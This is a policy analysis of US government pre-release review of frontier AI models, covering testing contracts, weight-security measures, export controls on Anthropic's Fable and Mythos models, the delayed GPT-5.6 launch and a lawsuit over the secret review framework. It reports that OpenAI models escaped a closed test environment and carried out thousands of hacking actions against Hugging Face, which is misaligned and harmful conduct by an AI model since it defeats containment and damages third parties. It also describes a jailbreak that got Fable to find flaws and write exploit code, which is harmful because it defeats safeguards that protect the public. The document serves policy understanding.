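A contract should first settle what the agency may use the model for. Testing whether a model can attack a power station takes much the same work as testing whether it would be useful for attacking one abroad. The Congressional Research Service expects agencies to use the review period to examine models for both offensive and defensive uses. A company that objects to offensive use needs a clause that limits the agency to evaluation and requires a separate agreement for anything else.

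Such a clause should also cover flaws a model finds in other companies' software during testing. The government decides through an internal process whether to report a flaw to the software's maker or keep it for intelligence work. A developer that wants every flaw repaired has to say so before the tests begin. The NSA may refuse, but the developer will then know the terms before agreeing to them.

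Retention needs its own clause because the order's limit of up to 30 days applies to the government's access to the model, not to how long officials may keep the model's answers, the company's documents or notes on how the model works. The developer cannot insist that the agency delete everything, because agencies may destroy federal records only under schedules approved by the National Archives and cannot destroy a record to avoid a pending FOIA request. The developer can more realistically list what the agency must return or erase, and keep its own most sensitive material off government machines.

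The protections in the order do not prevent one agency from passing information to another. The Trade Secrets Act forbids only disclosures that the law does not authorise, and agencies can often find legal authority to share information for official work. A developer might be happy to show its safeguards to CAISI but not to a law enforcement agency or a military command. The contract should name the agencies that may receive the material and require the developer's consent before anyone else gets it.

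Contractors are a greater commercial risk because some, such as Scale AI, which Meta partly owns, have ties to rivals. Congress dealt with comparable problems in the pesticide law described in the Supreme Court's Monsanto opinion. That law made wrongful disclosure a crime for both contractors and government employees, and barred the EPA from giving data to foreign or multinational pesticide companies without the submitter's consent. Congress could write similar rules for AI models. Until it does, developers have to rely on agreements that exclude competitors and their affiliates.

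Theft is the hardest risk to cover by contract. The Congressional Research Service warns that collecting sensitive model details in federal systems could attract attackers. The Trade Secrets Act will not deter a foreign spy. *Monsanto* concerned deliberate use and disclosure by officials, so it offers little help to a company whose model is stolen from a government computer. A contract can set security standards, require the agency to report a breach within hours, and assign liability for the damage. The agency may resist the liability term, since the value of a stolen frontier model could exceed its entire budget.

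The parties also need to decide who owns the results. Works that federal employees write as part of their jobs have no copyright in the United States, so anyone may reprint an official report once the government releases it. But both sides have a reasonable claim to a new method of getting past safeguards, because the developer wants to repair its model and the government may want to try the same attack on other companies' models. The contract can let both use the method while keeping it from the public until the developer has fixed the problem.

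The government also needs to protect its test questions. Questions sent through an API pass through the developer's servers, and a developer that trained its next model on them, even by accident, would ruin the test. The agreement should therefore bar the developer from training on the questions and limit which of its employees can see them.

Finally, the order does not guarantee that a developer will see its own results. If officials classify them, only employees with security clearances can read them, and those employees may be unable to tell uncleared colleagues what needs fixing. A useful agreement would require an unclassified summary whenever possible and set out when the company may publish it. The government has a fair reason to review the wording before publication, because a company could quote one reassuring sentence from a worrying report.

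Developers need similar terms for anything they share with trusted partners, as Morgan Lewis' *Executive Order Promotes Public-Private Cooperation on AI Innovation and Security* (2026) advises.

### Technical safeguards

A developer can best keep an agency from losing or misusing a model's weights by not giving the agency a copy. If the developer provides access through an API instead, it can switch off accounts when the access period ends and limit how many questions each account sends, which makes it harder to train a rival model on the answers. Someone who steals a tester's password can use the model for a while but cannot copy its weights.

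If a classified test requires a copy of the model on government machines, the agency can keep those machines in a facility with no connection to the internet. It can have guards keep phones and storage devices out, and it can require two people to be present whenever anyone handles the weights.

The facility can also limit how much data leaves each day. Suppose Heron's weights take up one terabyte and the facility's outbound connection allows only one gigabyte of test results per day. A thief using that connection would need about 1,000 days to copy the model and would have only 3% of it after 30 days. The limit does not stop someone from carrying out a disk, so the physical controls are still necessary.

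A developer can keep some control over a copy of its model in government hands by delivering the weights encrypted and keeping the key on its own system. Some processors can prove which software they are running before they receive the key, and then decrypt the weights only inside protected memory. An agency could run the approved tests on such a machine without being able to copy the weights in readable form. But a completely isolated machine cannot contact the developer for the key, so someone has to bring the key to it. Researchers have also repeatedly broken protections of this kind, often by tampering with the hardware, and the government would have physical access to the hardware.

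Logs help each side check that the other is following the agreement. The agency can record who used the model, when and for what, and the developer can count the questions that reached its servers. If the agency's count differs from the developer's, someone may have used the model outside the agreed tests. For classified work, the agency could keep the full questions and give the developer only the times, account names and number of requests. That would reveal unusually heavy use but not whether an official had asked the model to plan a real attack, so a cleared inspector would have to read a sample. The logs also need protection, because they may contain the model's most dangerous answers and are records that a journalist can request.

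At the end of the test, the agency can erase the weights and destroy every copy of the encryption key. If it stored the weights only in encrypted form, destroying the key also makes any forgotten backups unreadable. The agency can then sign a certificate that it has done this, which the developer can rely on in court if the agency has lied or been careless. The certificate cannot prove that nobody made a readable copy during the test, and the testers will still know what they learned about how the model works.

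## Export controls on Anthropic and the delayed launch of GPT-5.6

In June 2026, before the federal framework was ready, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep two models from foreigners, and White House offices asked OpenAI to hold back the general release of GPT-5.6. Both episodes raised doubts about whether developers are free to refuse bad contract terms, which they need to be in order to negotiate better ones.

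### The order against Anthropic

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small number of Glasswing partners. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable had much stronger safeguards against hacking. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, UK AISI, private testers and the company's own staff had spent thousands of hours in total attacking these safeguards before launch.

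Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a way past the safeguards. They got Fable to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly alerted Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Senior officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to withdraw the models voluntarily, and he refused. According to Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*, a White House official told Politico that the administration had spent hours "begging" Anthropic to cooperate and turned to export controls as a last resort.

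Anthropic received the Commerce Department's letter at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) describes a copy that Bloomberg obtained. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give either model to a "foreign person" anywhere in the world, and he threatened criminal and civil penalties. He did not explain why. "Foreign person" covers people who are neither US citizens nor lawful permanent residents, so the order also applied to some of Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, and it switched off both models for everyone that night.

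Anthropic complied but called the response disproportionate. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reported that several less capable models could find the same flaws, and that every model the company tried could reproduce the attack code. Anthropic ran these tests itself and cited them in its own defence, but nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts made a similar point in an open letter, which said Anthropic's models were good at finding flaws but "not uniquely good".

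David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, gave a much more alarming account, saying the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and accusing Anthropic of putting a consumer product ahead of safety (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Officials had reason to worry about more than the flaws in Amazon's report, because Fable's safeguards were all that separated the public from Mythos's hacking ability, and a small bypass might lead to a larger one. But the government has published no evidence that this happened.

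### How the restriction ended

Anthropic's engineers met Commerce officials on 15 June. White House officials told WIRED that they would allow the models back only if Anthropic guaranteed that nobody could get around the safeguards on any of its frontier models. Security experts said such a guarantee might be impossible, and the government eventually accepted much less.

Anthropic trained a new classifier, a small AI system that screens requests to the main model. It blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks harmless programming requests more often. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If this account is accurate, it weakens the case for shutting down the model while it still had the old safeguards.

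On 26 June Lutnick allowed about 100 American companies, federal agencies and national laboratories to use Mythos 5. Reddie (2026) explains in *Commerce eased its block on Anthropic's Mythos but major questions remain* that the permission also covered these organizations' foreign employees and Anthropic's own. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable became available to the public again the next day.

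By then, Anthropic had committed to giving officials expanded early access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards. It had also agreed to tell the government about serious jailbreaks, supply computing power for official research, and work with other developers on a common security standard. Lutnick reserved the right to "reevaluate" if the company did not keep its commitments.

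### The request to OpenAI

While Anthropic was still negotiating, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the White House science office asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. Chief executive Sam Altman told staff about the request on 24 June, and two days later OpenAI opened a preview to around 20 companies.

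In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), named after the most powerful of the three versions, OpenAI wrote that it had shown officials its plans and the models' capabilities before the launch. It was starting the release with trusted partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". It also wrote that such a process should not become the "long-term default" because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including cyber defenders.

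Accounts differ on whether OpenAI or the government had the final say over these partners. OpenAI said it shared names and the government gave feedback, according to Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*. But in a memo to staff, quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 rollout now requires US government approval*, Altman said the government was approving access "on a customer by customer basis". If officials only gave feedback, OpenAI could have admitted a customer they disliked. But if their approval was required, they had a veto and were using it before anyone had written criteria for trusted partners.

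OpenAI assessed Sol as below the company's critical threshold for cyber capability. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found flaws and some building blocks for an attack but did not produce a complete working attack by itself. CAISI ran further tests during the preview, and OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. On 8 July, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had given a "green light" for a broad launch. A White House official objected to the phrase, saying that "no such permission is required or granted".

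OpenAI released all three versions of GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. Altman said that day that the company had made "many changes" during its talks with officials, including Lutnick and Bessent, but he did not describe them (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made 'many changes' during talks with U.S*). Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the delay made GPT-5.6 safer.

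The table shows which customers had access to each model on the main dates.

| Date in 2026 | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | General public | Selected Glasswing partners | None |
| 12 June, after the order | None | None | None |
| 26 June | None | About 100 US organisations | About 20 companies |
| 1 July | General public | Approved US organisations | Preview partners |
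| 9 July | General public | Selected partners | General public |

### The legal authority for the controls

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs most American export controls on civilian technology. It can privately send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately. The bureau has often used these letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls” Directive* accepts that such letters are familiar but calls the breadth of the Anthropic order unprecedented, since it covered every foreign national, including those living in the United States.

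Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two provisions Lutnick cited. One is a regulation about military-intelligence users from a defined set of countries, including Russia and China, which makes it an odd basis for keeping a model from a Canadian programmer. The other, part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security.

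Both provisions assume that something is being exported. Export law covers sending technology abroad and also "deemed exports", which are releases of technology or source code to a foreigner in the United States. Giving a foreign engineer a copy of a model's weights would fit that description fairly well. But an ordinary customer sends a question to Anthropic's servers and gets an answer back without seeing the weights. The bureau explained in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the law already clearly covered it.

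The government could reply that foreign rivals can copy a model through distillation, so access amounts to release. Or it could adopt Rozenshtein's suggestion that some answers are controlled technology because they contain information needed to carry out cyberattacks. The second argument is better, but it would justify blocking dangerous answers more easily than blocking a foreigner's request for help with a spreadsheet. Rozenshtein considers the legal framework at least plausible on its face. The framework looks sound when applied to model weights, but weak when applied to everyday use of a chatbot.

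Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, told a House committee in July that the controls had no interagency review and did not need one (S&P Global, 2026). Two Democrats and two Republicans had already written to Lutnick to ask whether he had followed the interagency and public-notice process that the 2018 Act sets out for identifying emerging technologies, and whether he had tested rival models against the same standard (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”*, 2026).

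### The argument that this is licensing

In an article for the Center for American Progress, Adam Conner makes the fullest case for calling the system de facto licensing. A licensing authority sets the standards a product must meet and decides who can have it early and when the public can buy it. Conner argues that the administration had come to do all three for frontier models without a statute. He accepts that no single step created a licensing regime, since the order only invites cooperation, the export controls applied to one company, and OpenAI agreed to a request.

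The argument is that after 12 June, any developer that received a polite request from the White House knew what had happened to the last company that refused one. Officials would not have to issue another order as long as developers believed they might, so on this view the lack of further orders is not reassuring.

Kessler's testimony is stronger evidence for this than anything Conner cites. A congressman asked whether the government could compel the next frontier laboratory to come forward. Kessler replied that his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to restrict access to models whose developers bypassed the process in the June order, and that companies now knew this. Kessler, who runs export controls, was presenting them as the consequence of staying out of a voluntary programme. Lutnick had also written on X that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5",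 according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. That was accurate while Fable needed a licence, but it is hard to reconcile with the White House's insistence a week later that it does not approve releases.

Like Trump's opponents, Dean Ball, the main author of the administration's own AI Action Plan, describes an "informal" licensing regime. He complained that its approval requirements "change constantly and are always a secret, even to the administration itself". Ball had an interest in the outcome because he was about to join OpenAI, but his point is practical. A company that applies for an ordinary licence can usually read the criteria and appeal a rejection. Under an informal system, it can face the same delay without either protection.

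### The case against calling it licensing

The order rules out mandatory licensing, and Anthropic's release of Fable on 9 June without anyone's permission is good evidence that no such requirement was in force then. The government intervened three days later, based on new information about a safeguard. That looks more like a product recall than licensing, because the government acted against one product already on the market and did not require approval before release.

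There was also a real security problem. Anthropic considered Mythos 5 too dangerous for general release, and it acknowledged that someone would probably find a universal jailbreak of Fable eventually. Such a jailbreak would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities. The warning came from a company with a large stake in Anthropic's success, so it had no obvious reason to exaggerate. Officials asked for a voluntary withdrawal before compelling one. Even Conner concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

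Developers had their own reasons to cooperate. OpenAI wanted to help design a "repeatable process" for later launches, and it could hardly do that without working with the officials writing the rules. Altman said the testing was good "as long as the process is understandable, fair and quick". Days before the letter arrived, Amodei had written that the government should be able to block models that present unacceptable risks, but he also wanted outside assessment and protection against political favouritism. Anthropic complained that the June order met none of its standards for a fair process.

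Kessler also defended the controls as a step toward objective standards for the whole government, according to Swift (2026), in *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards*. Improvisation is easier to excuse in a first case than in later ones, but the administration lost much of that excuse in August, when it finished its standards and kept them secret.

### How voluntary the two launches were

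Four questions are more useful than whether a framework is called voluntary: what happens if a developer refuses, whether it can leave, who decides the release date, and whether a court can review the decision.

Anthropic let the government test Fable before launch but refused a later request to withdraw it. That refusal left the company without its two best models for 18 days, shortly after it had filed confidentially to sell shares to the public. The episode doesn't show what happens to a developer that declines testing altogether, and neither does OpenAI's case, because OpenAI agreed. According to a source cited in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's ChatGPT-5.6 gets the same banhammer treatment as Anthropic’s Mythos*, Washington had cautioned OpenAI against releasing the model without approval. If the source is right, OpenAI had reason to expect some penalty for refusing, even though nobody had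 specified one.

OpenAI could legally have left the arrangement at any time by opening GPT-5.6 to everyone. Anthropic had no such option while the controls lasted, and it could not have moved its models to another country because sending the weights abroad would have been an export. It has been free to stop cooperating since 30 June, but Lutnick's reservation makes that risky. After the controls ended, Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government on which other Glasswing partners could have Mythos 5.

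Anthropic chose the day Fable went on sale, but Lutnick decided when it could return. The White House maintains that OpenAI alone decided the timing of GPT-5.6. However, Altman wrote on 26 June that the company had planned an open launch that day and changed the plan at the government's request, so officials caused the delay. It is disputed whether they also chose the 9 July date, though the distinction may matter little to a company waiting for a "green light".

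Judicial review is the weakest protection. The U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure* (2024) exempts these export-control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law courts normally use to strike down arbitrary decisions by federal agencies. A company can still argue that an official violated the Constitution or plainly exceeded the powers Congress gave, but this seldom works. In the D.C. Circuit's *Changji Esquel Textile Co. v. Raimondo* (2022), a Chinese textile company argued that officials had exceeded their powers by putting it on an export blacklist, and the court upheld the denial of an injunction. Anthropic might have done better, given the doubts about whether a chatbot's answer is an export, but it chose to negotiate.

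A customer, the American legal-technology company Legion LegalTech, sued on 23 June but dropped the case once access returned, so no court has ruled on whether the control was lawful. A control that lasts less than three weeks will usually end before a judge can decide that. OpenAI would have had even less to challenge in court, because the government had only made a request and the company had accepted it.

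The controls on Anthropic were compulsory, while OpenAI's delay was legally voluntary but much less clearly voluntary in practice. "De facto licensing" fairly describes the pressure on a developer whose model alarms officials, but two launches in one month are weak evidence that every frontier model needs permission.

### What the record shows about motive

Critics suspect the administration was punishing Anthropic. The Pentagon had declared the company a "supply chain risk" in February, and the two sides were still in court in November. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the export controls, writing that they proved the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out. Rozenshtein adds that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities.

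This is all consistent with retaliation, but officials may instead have been responding to the risks of Fable itself. They had a recent report of a bypass in Fable, and Anthropic had just refused to withdraw the model. They may not have faced either problem with another company. They also lifted the controls within three weeks, which would be odd if they were retaliating, although they got substantial commitments first. Kessler denied that the decision rested on a phone call from Jassy and said it was "based on our evaluation of the risks". The department has not published that evaluation, so nobody outside the government can rule out either explanation.

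OpenAI's motives are somewhat clearer. The company said a short preview was the best route to a wide release, which could reflect fear of export controls, a wish to influence the new framework, or both. Conner considers it certain that OpenAI took note of what had happened to Anthropic. This is surely right, since the whole industry was watching, but it does not show that fear was the main reason OpenAI agreed.

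### Customers and foreign users

Anthropic's customers had no notice or transition period. Legion told the court that losing access was causing "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm to its developers in Canada. Al Carns, a British MP and former armed forces minister, said that a foreign government had turned the model off while British researchers were studying it, companies were testing it and hospitals were piloting it. Organisations that were using Mythos 5 to repair their software also lost access under the order, while any attacker with a different model could carry on as before.

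The GPT-5.6 delay did less damage than the export controls on Anthropic because no business depended on the model yet. Customers waited two weeks for a better model and kept using the existing one in the meantime. Suddenly withdrawing a released model breaks products that depend on it. Review before release therefore disrupts customers much less, provided that the government doesn't reopen the question soon after launch.

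Lawyers soon began treating the loss of a model as an ordinary business risk. Brian Hengesbaugh of Baker McKenzie advised companies to include it in their continuity plans. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, Greenberg Traurig told developers and their customers to consider whether they needed internal controls on the nationality of AI users. If a developer could separate American users from foreign ones, a future order would not have to shut out everyone. But officials might find it easier to issue an order that cut off only foreign customers.

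Foreign buyers can also turn to other models. Bruno Retailleau, a candidate for the French presidency, said that a country dependent on others for its technology "can be unplugged overnight". CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* warns that overly strict controls encourage buyers to switch to alternatives, even inferior ones, and other countries to develop them. Chinese open-weight models are an obvious alternative. The security experts who wrote to Lutnick estimated that they are only months behind the best American models, and a hospital that has downloaded the weights can keep using them regardless of what any government decides.

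## The unpublished federal framework and the campaign to release it

When GPT-5.6 went on general release on 9 July, officials had about three weeks left to write down the review process they had been improvising. They met the deadline with a seven-page text, which they showed to selected companies but refused to publish. The public's knowledge of the text comes from people who told reporters about the briefings and from the government's explanation in court of why it is withholding it.

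### Who saw the text

On 3 August a White House official said the framework "was complete by the deadline" of 1 August, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already given feedback on a draft, and the official said the administration was engaging with "many more" companies. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported that the White House would not say who had seen the text or when companies would start to use it.

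The next day officials went through the framework with industry staff at the White House. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and "a variety of smaller companies" among those present. But Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, cites a source who said only a handful of companies were in the room when officials discussed the framework. Both accounts may be right, because Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) refers to several meetings that day.

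A month later Gold (2026), in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*, reported that the administration had generally kept smaller and open-source companies out of its conversations. Openness alone can't explain who was included, since Nvidia was, and it is one of the main American developers of open-weight models. Size and existing contacts seem to explain it better. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had met Trump, Bessent and Lutnick the week before, according to Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models*.

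### What the framework reportedly contains

People briefed on the meetings told Axios that the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. It does not clearly define state-of-the-art capabilities or national security risks. If these accounts are accurate, the definition differs from the June order, which does not distinguish closed models from open ones and makes cyber capability the only trigger. The framework might therefore cover a closed model that is poor at hacking but could help someone design a pathogen.

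Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) also reported the exemption for open models in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, citing three people familiar with the policy. Mitchell reported that officials told companies they were considering adding open-weight models later, so the exemption may not last. For now, the framework does not cover the Chinese releases that worry Washington most, although a voluntary scheme had little influence over Chinese companies anyway. The position of American open-weight developers is unclear, as Nolan found that even companies working with open weights did not know whether they could submit a model.

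During the government's 30 days with a model, it must be kept in a high-security environment, with a log of everyone who uses it. The reports do not make clear whether that environment belongs to the developer or the government. This matters because officials would probably hold a copy of the weights if the model were in a government facility.

Employees would also have only limited access to the model in that period. Nolan takes this to mean the developer's own staff. If so, the limit would begin to address a gap in many review schemes, which don't cover the internal use that often comes before a model is sold. The risk of such use had become clear in July, when OpenAI models escaped a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. According to Mitchell, Hugging Face counted 17,600 hacking actions in five days. But a limit that starts 30 days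 before release would not cover a model still in early testing. It could also set back a developer whose engineers use each new model to build the next one.

Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible. Testers would then examine nearly the same product that customers will get, including its safeguards, but the developer would have little time to fix any problems they find. Officials from several parts of the administration will take part in the review, so a company with a complaint may not know whom to contact.

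These reports had not settled the basic questions by 13 October. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) asked which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The leaks partly answer the first two questions. Axios could not establish whether any foreign governments would qualify as trusted partners.

### What the two letters asked for

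Five Democratic senators (Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff, Mark Warner, Christopher Coons and Mark Kelly) wrote to six senior officials on 3 August. The senators asked nine questions and requested an unclassified reply within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026).

They asked how the administration decides that a model is risky enough to restrict, which laws it relies on, and which agencies and officials decide. They also asked whether independent experts could take part in the benchmarking, and what a company can do when it disagrees, including whether it gets notice, a timetable, a chance to submit evidence and an appeal.

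The senators also asked how officials distinguish an isolated jailbreak from a repairable weakness or an unacceptable capability, and how they will treat developers with comparable models consistently. They asked what law allows officials to request changes to a model informally while a company fears export controls, and how officials record such requests. They also asked how the administration would avoid cutting off customers, allies, infrastructure operators and foreign employees, and finally whether its actions were pushing buyers towards Chinese models.

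Most of this concerns the government's power to restrict a model, which it had just used against Anthropic. None of the nine questions is directly about how officials choose trusted partners. The evidence about Chinese models is also thin. The senators noted that one blacklisted Chinese laboratory's share price roughly doubled after the June controls, but share prices move for many reasons. They added that the company that OpenAI's models attacked had to use a Chinese model to investigate, because the safeguards on American models interfered. The senators suspect that American laboratories are overcorrecting because the rules are unpredictable. Anthropic's stricter replacement classifier is consistent with that view, though publishing the framework would not by itself make any model less cautious.

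On 9 September, 28 organisations wrote to Trump to demand that the government disclose the framework's "standards, requirements, structure, and operational details". Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the Center for Democracy and Technology led the effort, and the other signatories ranged from Public Citizen on the left to Americans for Prosperity on the right. The organisations accepted that the government might have legitimate reasons to withhold some portions, but did not specify which ones.

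The groups argued that whoever gets a model first has some power to keep it from everyone else, so the public needs to be able to see how officials use that power. They added that Congress was writing its own AI rules and should be able to read the administration's. Their third argument was about competition, the issue that most directly affects other developers.

### The government's answer in court

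Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, asked four federal offices for the framework's text on 7 August and sued them on 1 September. In the *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion* (2026), its lawyers argued that the June order classifies only the benchmarking and does not provide for keeping the rest of the framework secret. They quoted a White House official who had told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The lawyers also argued that models were already going through the review, and that the public could not examine the rules in time to affect those releases.

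The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the administration then declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The small news site behind Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) gives the details of the refusal, dated 30 October. The government had found 30 records with 60 pages in total, and it withheld every page:

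| Records | Pages | Dates in 2026 | FOIA exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The framework, titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 | 31 July | 1, 3 and 5 |
| A draft executive order on AI security | 7 | 24 May | 5 |
| 28 messages telling AI laboratories which trusted partners could use a covered model before release | 46 | 25 June to 17 September | 1, 3 and 4 |

The government's claims for withholding the framework itself look weak. Exemption 1 requires proper classification, and the government argued that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". Yet an official had implied in August that the text was unclassified, and officials had gone through it with company staff. The government may have classified it later, or only part of it may be sensitive. Exemption 3 rests on the 2015 information-sharing law, but rules for submitting a model are not obviously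 threat information. Exemption 5 protects internal deliberations and advice, but the framework is a finished policy that officials have shown to the industry. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, who filed his own request, told Mitchell that final decisions like this are "textbook public records".

The government has a better case for withholding the partner lists. It says they derive from confidential customer lists that companies submitted to the Office of the National Cyber Director, and customer lists are a typical example of what Exemption 4 protects. The order named the National Cyber Director as someone to consult, but by the government's account, his office now collects the names, and it answered the records request for all four defendants.

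The first of these messages went out on 25 June, the day before OpenAI opened its GPT-5.6 preview. Officials were therefore telling laboratories who the trusted partners were five weeks before they had a final framework. Bot Mutiny describes these partners as "cleared" for access. If that is the government's term, it supports Sam Altman's statement to his staff that officials were approving customers one by one.

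Protect Democracy had also asked for the legal authority behind the framework, and the government pointed to the draft order. This suggests that the four offices had no separate legal opinion on the framework. One could still exist at an agency the lawsuit does not cover, such as the War Department, Homeland Security or the Justice Department. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the exemptions when it published its account on 6 November.

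### The advantage of knowing the rules

A company that knows how a review works can prepare for it. The 28 organisations argued that sharing the framework only with the largest companies could entrench those companies' models, and Stan makes a similar argument.

Suppose the review requires a secure environment with detailed access logs, which takes eight weeks to build. The developer of Heron, the imaginary model from earlier sections, learned of this requirement at the August briefing and built the environment while Heron was still in training. A rival with an equally good model learns of it only when it asks for a review, so it launches eight weeks later. Leaks reduce this advantage, and this requirement has in fact leaked, but the rival cannot know what else the companies at the briefing heard.

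Even those who attended gained only a limited advantage. Mitchell reports that some felt they had received little guidance on how the framework would work. None of them got a clear definition of "state-of-the-art", and the June order keeps the benchmark classified. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had the further advantage of commenting on a draft. Officials had good reason to ask companies with frontier models whether the process was workable, but those companies could also have suggested requirements they already met and smaller rivals did not. Neither the draft nor their comments are public, so outsiders cannot tell whether they did.

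Most of the argument does not apply to a developer whose model would never be covered. Such a developer has no review to prepare for and can launch at once, while larger rivals wait up to 30 days. Nolan notes that some people expect the exemption for open models to help companies trying to catch up.

Such a developer could still lose customers. Some open-source supporters fear that buyers will prefer closed models they see as "government-approved". Publishing the framework might not change that preference, but it would let buyers see what the approval means. A hospital choosing software might give the review less weight if it learned that officials had tested the model's hacking ability but not the reliability of its medical answers.

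A developer also has to know that its model will never be covered. A company a year behind the leaders can be fairly confident of that, but one three months behind cannot. Such a company has the strongest complaint, because it must decide whether to pay for extra security and plan for a delay without knowing whether either will be necessary.

Small AI companies are often also customers of the large ones. A start-up that builds security products on a large company's model competes with trusted partners that get the same model weeks earlier. It would gain more from learning how trusted partners are chosen than from learning how officials test a model.

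The competition argument does not require publication, because the White House could remove most of the unfairness by sending the seven pages to any developer that asked. The case for releasing them to the public rests on the need to check how officials use their power.

### The case for secrecy

According to Mitchell, defenders of the secrecy have cited national security and said that the framework is still evolving. National security is a strong reason to withhold the tests and the threshold, since publishing them could guide attackers, help developers train models specifically to pass the tests, or expose intelligence techniques.

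None of this applies to a description of who submits what to whom. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute allowed that officials might have good reasons to classify the benchmark, but saw "no good reason to hide how the program works". Officials could black out any sensitive passages, such as any about the facilities that hold the models. They maintain that they cannot usefully separate any part of the seven pages for release. That is hard to believe, because reporters summarised the main provisions within days and no harm from those reports has come to light.

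Secrecy may also protect the text less well than officials hope. People at several companies know what is in it, so a foreign intelligence service could try to get it from any of those companies, while the public has to rely on news reports.

The second reason has some merit, because a published rule is harder to change quickly and a company might rely on an old version. But NIST regularly publishes drafts and revises them after comments. Officials could date each version and list the changes. This would also help developers, since an unannounced change could disrupt a launch planned around the earlier rules.

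Developers may also want some secrecy, because rivals who learned that a company had just submitted a model could guess its launch date. Officials can avoid this by not naming the model until its general release.

### What officials could publish

The organisations that wrote to Trump left open where to draw the line. A reasonable rule would be to publish whatever helps outsiders check the officials without helping anyone attack a computer or cheat on a test. Six kinds of information meet that standard:

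| What officials could publish | What an outsider could then check |
|---|---|
| Names of participating developers | Whether only large companies take part, and whether a company that advertises its participation has really joined |
| The procedure, including who receives a model, who tests it and where they keep it | Whether officials treated two rival developers in the same way, and which office to question when something goes wrong |
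| Deadlines for designating a model and for ending government access | Whether a launch was late because officials missed their own deadline |
| Criteria for trusted partners | Whether a known partner qualifies, and whether a rejected utility had a reasonable claim |
| The appeals process | Whether a company can get a second decision from someone who did not make the first |
| Yearly totals of models submitted and designated, partners accepted and rejected by industry, appeals won, and serious flaws fixed | How often the review changes anything, and whether some industries get most of the places |

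Totals reveal more when the numbers are small. If officials designated only two models in a year, anyone who followed the industry could probably guess which ones. That would do little harm, since companies already advertise how well such models can hack.

Whether to publish partners' names is harder to decide. Thieves looking for a password to steal could use a list of hospitals and utilities with early access to a powerful hacking model to pick their targets. The risk falls sharply at general release, because anyone can then buy access. Officials could publish the number of partners in each industry immediately, then wait until the model is on sale to name the partners that agree to it. Outsiders could then compare the names with the selection criteria, though too late to help an organisation that had wrongly been denied early access.

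Officials should keep the test questions and the exact threshold secret, and withhold the details of each flaw until users have installed the patch. The threshold may have to stay secret for as long as it is in use, which raises the worry that officials could quietly move it for a favoured company. To help address this, the NSA could use Anthropic's method for its ledger of flaws and publish a hash of the threshold each time it changes. Outsiders would see when the threshold changed but not how, and a congressional committee with access to the text could later confirm that nobody had altered it.

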